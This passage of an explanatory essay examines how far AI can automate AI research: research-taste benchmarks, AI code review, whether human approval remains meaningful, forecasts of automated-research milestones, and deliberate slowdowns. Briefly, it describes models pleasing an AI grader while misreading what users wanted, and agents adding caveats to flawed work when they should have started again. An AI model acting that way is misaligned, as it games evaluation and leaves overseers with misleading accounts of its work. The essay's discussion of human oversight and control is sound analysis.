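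A larger study found the same weakness in turning a promising topic into a workable plan. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave agents the literature of four research areas through 2025 and compared their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The agents' proposals scored 18% on a scale where 100% is how well the human papers match one another. The agents often found the same problems as people but seldom the same approaches, and adding many more agents didn't close the gap.

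A proposal nobody else has made could be the best one, so differing from other researchers isn't necessarily bad taste. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The ideas that no human paper shared got the worst reviews. However, the study includes small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models might do better.

### Judging other people's proposals

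A system that can't invent good projects might still recognise them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

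The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while the estimate for human researchers was 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

The human estimate of 77% also needs some care, because it uses scores that researchers revised after talking to a colleague, on pairs chosen for large differences. Before these discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The models had no such discussion. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right.

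Models may also be judging proposals by the wrong features. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that many models change their answers to two-choice questions about taste when the options swap places.

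*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether agents can judge their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and other agents then attempted all of them. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The agents had also ranked their own proposals, but their top-ranked proposals were not measurably better than the ones they had written down first.

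### Checking results

People still play an important part in checking code, partly because agents produce so much of it. If reading an Anthropic engineer's daily code took an hour in 2024, reading eight times as much would take the whole working day. Human review has become a bottleneck at the company, and reviewers who want to keep up have to read less carefully or leave more of the reviewing to machines.

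A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is valuable because people had missed all of those bugs. But if serious bugs still get past human reviewers at the same rate per line, eight times as much code would leave more than five times as many bugs as before, even with the Claude reviewer catching a third of them. The rate may have changed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

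Research results are harder to check than code, because a wrong conclusion doesn't crash anything. In *TasteVal*, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to treat a chance increase in score as a real improvement.

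An AI reviewer helps only if the agent can use the review. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviews contained many of the criticisms that human experts later made. But the reviews listed the worst flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents added caveats to their papers when they should have started again.

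It is also unclear how well AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Approving bad research also seems to be a common error. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 proposals based on conference submissions to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. Kanke summarises the result as a strong bias towards approval.

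### Holding authority

People still seem to make the largest decisions at AI companies. According to Kanke, METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading AI companies and saw no sign that any company let agents set its research agenda or budget.

It is less certain that these people can still judge what they approve. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop working on the code themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one remark, but it describes the kind of loss that would make human approval a formality.

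A company could measure how well its approvers catch faults by adding known faults to some proposed changes and recording how often the approvers reject those changes. If they approve faulty and sound changes equally often, the approval step delays changes without controlling their quality.

### Whether research taste will be automated

Anthropic suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later learns. Its example is explaining why a joke is funny, which models once did badly. *TasteVal* is the best evidence for this view. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03, so in about three years models went from far below the experts to above them at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add that companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill, so progress could speed up if they start.

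The main objection is that taste in choosing problems is hard to train because scoring it takes so much time and compute. A computer can score a coding attempt in minutes, but learning whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months and a large training run. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents can't find good hypotheses, or learn when to start over, by repeatedly keeping whatever raises a number. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects agents to take over tasks with a numerical result, while people still decide which numbers are worth raising.

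Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that progress on checkable tasks doesn't imply progress on other tasks, and that many copies of one model will tend to converge on the same ideas. This happened in Kanke's study, where four models each worked on one of the papers twice, once alone and once as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment.

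GPT-6.2 Astra is also consistent with the objection. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as very intelligent but unwise. It can solve extremely hard problems and please an AI grader, according to the article, but is poor at working out what the user wanted.

Even without a score that is easy to compute, models could learn from past research decisions whose consequences are already known. Anthropic's next-step test used such decisions, and a company that keeps records of its research has a great many of them. However, the records can't show what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently.

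A third position is that most progress needs little taste because, as Anthropic argues, it is incremental. The human attempts in *TasteVal* are consistent with this. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% only tuned a known method, and 8% changed a method's structure. No submission from the experts or the models contained a component that was new to the literature. But the study gave everyone a problem to solve. A company has to choose among hundreds of modest improvements, and choosing well may take a lot of taste even if none of them is original.

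This argument also supports premise 5 less than it seems to, because the loop still depends on people even if they only choose directions. It supports the premise only if the choice matters so little that an agent with mediocre taste would do about as well.

An experiment could help decide between these views. A company would list many possible research projects, have senior researchers choose some and agents choose others, and choose the rest at random. Every chosen project would get the same computing power and the same agents to carry it out. After several months, the company would measure how much each project had improved its models.

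| Result | View it supports |
|---|---|
| All three groups of projects do about equally well | Most progress needs little taste |
| Agents choose as well as people, and both beat the random draw | AI can learn taste |
| People choose better, but each new model narrows the gap | AI is learning taste |
| People choose better, and the gap stays while coding improves | Taste needs a training signal that is still missing |

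Research projects vary so much in their results that the company would need many of them, and it would have to repeat the experiment with later models to tell the last two rows apart. Hiding the scores in *TasteVal* is an easier partial test. If the lack of a score holds models back, the gap between their results with visible and hidden scores should widen with newer models. So far, hiding the scores has cut the newer model's multiplier by about half and the older one's by slightly more, so there is no sign of a widening gap, but two models and four tasks are very little evidence.

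## Forecasts of when people stop being central

Several forecasters have tried to predict when AI research will stop needing people. They choose a milestone, find a measure of progress towards it, guess what level that measure must reach, and extrapolate the trend to get a date. People who accept the same data can differ by years because the data don't show what level is high enough.

### Two milestones

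The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", publishes the most detailed forecasts. It uses two main milestones for AI research:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

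No company faces either choice, and people can still matter a lot after AI reaches the milestone. Suppose a company's engineers would produce 10 units of work a day without AI, the AI would produce 12 without engineers, and together they produce 30. The AI is an Automated Coder, but the engineers are still central in the sense that dismissing them would cut the company's output by 60%.

The group sometimes describes the milestones in stronger terms. In its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, an Automated Coder replaces the entire coding staff and a Superhuman AI Researcher makes all human researchers obsolete. The AI in the example meets the earlier description of an Automated Coder but not this stronger one.

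### Extrapolating time horizons

The group's original method starts with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters assume that the horizon keeps doubling and guess how long it must be for an AI to qualify as an Automated Coder. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, assumed a doubling time of four months and a required horizon of one year at 80% reliability.

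If an agent's 80% horizon is two hours, it has to grow a thousandfold to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. That takes about ten doublings, or 40 months at four months per doubling. With Kokotajlo's earlier doubling time of 5.5 months, it would take 55 months. He had also required a three-year horizon, which adds about six months at the faster pace. The assumed growth rate therefore matters more here than a threefold difference in the required horizon.

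The full model adjusts this trend. Growth in computing power or staff may slow, which would delay the milestone, while AI that speeds up research would bring it forward. Horizons may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The group admits that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

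The trend could also slow for reasons unrelated to these adjustments. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post about METR's data, argued that the fast pace would probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly increase that share tenfold when it is 1%, but not when it is 50%. METR's November results still showed tenfold growth per year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the predicted period extends through 2027.

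### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method they preferred. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus 1. The method assumes that this part grows exponentially:

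uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*u* − 1) · 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u* is the present uplift and *d* is the doubling time in months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the time until it arrives is

*T* = *d* · log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling applies to the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, so uplift rises from 2 to 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. Starting from mid-August 2026, it reaches 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028. The table uses the same start date and changes one or two inputs at a time.

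| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 20 | February 2032 |

Lowering the present uplift from 2 to 1.2 cuts AI's contribution to a fifth of its previous size, but delays the forecast date by only a year, because the contribution grows fivefold in 2.3 doublings. The group takes 1.2 from its reading of the upper end of METR's second trial with programmers. That trial used older models, and METR thought its result was too low, so 1.2 is a pessimistic figure for August 2026. Even with that figure, an Automated Coder should be expected before 2030 if the doubling time is right.

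The doubling time is the weaker input. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The forecasters think employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this would affect the growth rate only if the bias had been increasing.

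That defence works if people exaggerate AI's contribution (the part of the speed-up above 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole speed-up. Suppose everyone reports 1.2 times their true speed-up. The true values are then about 1.04 and 3.33, and AI's contribution grew 56-fold instead of twelvefold. If people report 1.5 times their true speed-up, as in METR's first trial, the starting value falls below 1 and the formula can't give a doubling time. Small errors in the early survey can therefore cause large errors in the doubling time.

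The third method extrapolates revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on a capabilities index. The forecasters guess how much an AI company would be earning by the time it had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date and was somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is a weak reason for more confidence because the methods share one underlying model and the same person guessed the inputs to each.

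### How the dates moved

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, describes AI taking over research during 2027. According to the announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication, and other contributors expected it later. The announcement suggests reading the story as a fast scenario, around the 80th percentile for speed.

The table shows when Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland put the chance of an Automated Coder at 50%.

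| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group's December 2025 timelines were longer mainly because it had rebuilt its model, and new evidence played only a small part. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. With median inputs, the new model put full automation of coding in 2032, while the old one had put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028.

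The April revision was based much more on evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's improved task suite and results for new models, which suggested that time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also shortened the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was his judgement of what the measurements meant for real work.

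The group also tracks how closely events follow "AI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. But this average included benchmark scores and data centre construction, among other things. Uplift, which drives the scenario's feedback loop, had reached only 17% of its predicted value by the group's own estimate.

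### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic reversed that conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would otherwise be. By their reading, reality was five months ahead of "AI 2027" on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

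In the update, all the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had not expected even an Automated Coder, normally the earlier milestone, until 2030.

The model tracks research taste to get from coding to research. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in taste reached the milestone in July or September 2027. Other simple methods gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028. They extrapolated employees' reported uplift, the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated to various degrees, and how much each further point on the capabilities index added to uplift.

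The earliest date came from the full model. The forecasters simulated many possible futures and kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the acceleration in the remaining futures had grown more gradually.

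This procedure is reasonable if the model's structure matches how research works and only some of its numbers are wrong. But if the model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, its structure may be wrong too, and then the simulations that happened to match November are a poor guide to February. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and reached no strong conclusion.

The simple methods do not depend on the full model, but several rely on Anthropic's data. Some also use METR's estimate directly, and METR would not have been surprised if the total speed-up were only a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its effect would be a factor of 1.24, which is close to what the forecasters assumed for May and would leave a much smaller gap to account for in the November revision.

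Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the group went somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph of Anthropic's scores, when both leading companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

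That criticism applies to the long forecasts as well as the short ones. The forecasters' ranges allowed for large surprises. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's ran from January 2027 to January 2050. Kokotajlo's was much narrower and ended in April 2030. These intervals are a better guide to what the group knew than the medians people usually quote.

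### Dates from the companies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts a different event, a model training its own successor from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, does not expect AI research to become fully automated in 2026, but thinks a model could train its successor within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with models below the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Clark puts the chance of this happening in full by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In Clark's words, a person could tell the system to "Make a better version of yourself", and it would do so autonomously. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he also gives a 30% chance by 2027.

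Clark's event could happen without a Superhuman AI Researcher. An agent might produce a better model by following an established recipe on a larger computer, but not one as good as the best human researchers would have produced. The reverse is also possible, because a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher might not let it carry out a frontier training run alone. A forecast of one event is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

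OpenAI has set targets instead of publishing probabilities. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that an intern-level research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

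OpenAI used its own metrics to judge its AI research intern. The intern had to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune also reports OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. If three agents spend a day on experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, the ratio rises by as much as if they had done three people's jobs.

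Meeting the first target on time is some evidence that OpenAI can predict its own progress. But an intern can succeed while people still choose the problem and direct the work. The second target is harder to judge in advance, because "legitimate" could describe a competent junior colleague or the leader of a research programme.

In September, Anthropic published a measure that can show gradual change. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A rising share is easier to follow than a single target if the company keeps counting tasks the same way, but it can approach 100% while people still choose the prompts.

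Surveys of the wider field help little with these dates. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey gave a year and asked how likely a milestone was by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. The survey predates the coding agents that current forecasts depend on, so it is better evidence that experts' answers are unstable than that progress will be slow.

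### Reasons to doubt the dates

Even researchers who expected rapid progress have recently misjudged its pace. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) said that most routes to fully automated AI research before 2028 required a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic has since been faster than the trend. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in December 2025 and spent the next year shortening them. This record shows that the forecasts are very uncertain, but it doesn't show that the current dates are too early.

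A more basic objection is that forecasters are extrapolating the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. An organisation has to decide what to delegate, learn which results to trust, and rearrange work around the new tools, and we can infer little about how long this takes from a capability milestone.

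The objection is weaker inside an AI company than in a hospital or a court, because the company builds the tool, employs people who want to use it, and can change its working methods without asking anyone else. Even so, human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If people took weeks to check each large decision, a Superhuman AI Researcher that could do all the research might exist for some time before people stopped being central.

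Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. A model, its scaffold, its tests and the training pipeline are different things, and each needs its own signal of whether a change improved it. Salvaggio argues that a model can't currently produce equally good signals for all of them. This is a problem for any forecast that treats AI's contribution as a single, steadily rising number. Uplift could grow from 2 to 9 because agents write code faster, then stop because nobody has a good signal for choosing research directions.

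The AI Futures Project partly answers this by modelling research taste separately from coding. Agents have improved quickly at designing experiments when they are given the problem and, usually, the score to improve, but the evidence on choosing problems is much less favourable. The forecast depends on research taste that includes choosing problems, so basing it on the trend in experiment design could make the predicted date too early.

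John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is also more cautious. According to ABC News, he observes that people have used models to help build their successors for years, and that attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. On this view, AI's role in building better AI does not by itself indicate when people will stop being central. The objection would be stronger if progress depended mainly on big leaps, which is disputed.

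Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Salvaggio notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, which sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company that seems close to automating research is more attractive to investors. Axios likewise calls Anthropic's warnings about an intelligence explosion partly "a positioning play", but adds that this doesn't make them less real.

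Forecasters outside the companies have interests too. The AI Futures Project wants an urgent pause in frontier AI development, and early dates strengthen its case. Such interests are a reason to check a forecast's inputs, but not to assume the opposite of its conclusion. The group makes checking easier than most forecasters do by publishing its model and letting readers change the numbers. In its December update, it says that only some of those numbers are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

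### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The group's dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which may already be false at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping AI development but argues for slowing it enough to manage the risks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended.

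Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

These measures have a smaller estimated effect on the milestones than one might expect. The table combines results from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both of which use the AI Futures Project's model. The first column of results is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the second is for more general AI.

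| Measure | Delay to AI research milestone | Delay to more general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally | Not given separately |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks (Lifland), 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

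For the last measure, Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock's figures are for superintelligence, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Their rough agreement is unsurprising because both come from the same model.

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because research continues in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use six more weeks of improvements to the training recipe. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he is describing the effect on Anthropic's place in the race, not on when the first company reaches a milestone.

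During a waiting period, the company still has its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would take a little over nine days with the new model, so it loses less than five days. These losses add up over successive models and grow if each model brings a larger gain. A wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress therefore delays general AI more than it delays the first Superhuman AI Researcher.

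Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. Lifland is more positive about the method, partly because Anthropic will get practice using it, but wants much longer waits.

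All these estimates also depend on which developers slow down. If Anthropic waits and a rival doesn't, the rival may reach the milestone first, and Anthropic's restraint would hardly change the date. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

A slowdown on that scale would move the dates more than most disagreements about uplift or time horizons do. It would also make the forecasts harder to score. If companies and governments hold development back and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, the missed date will not show that the forecasters were wrong about what was technically possible.
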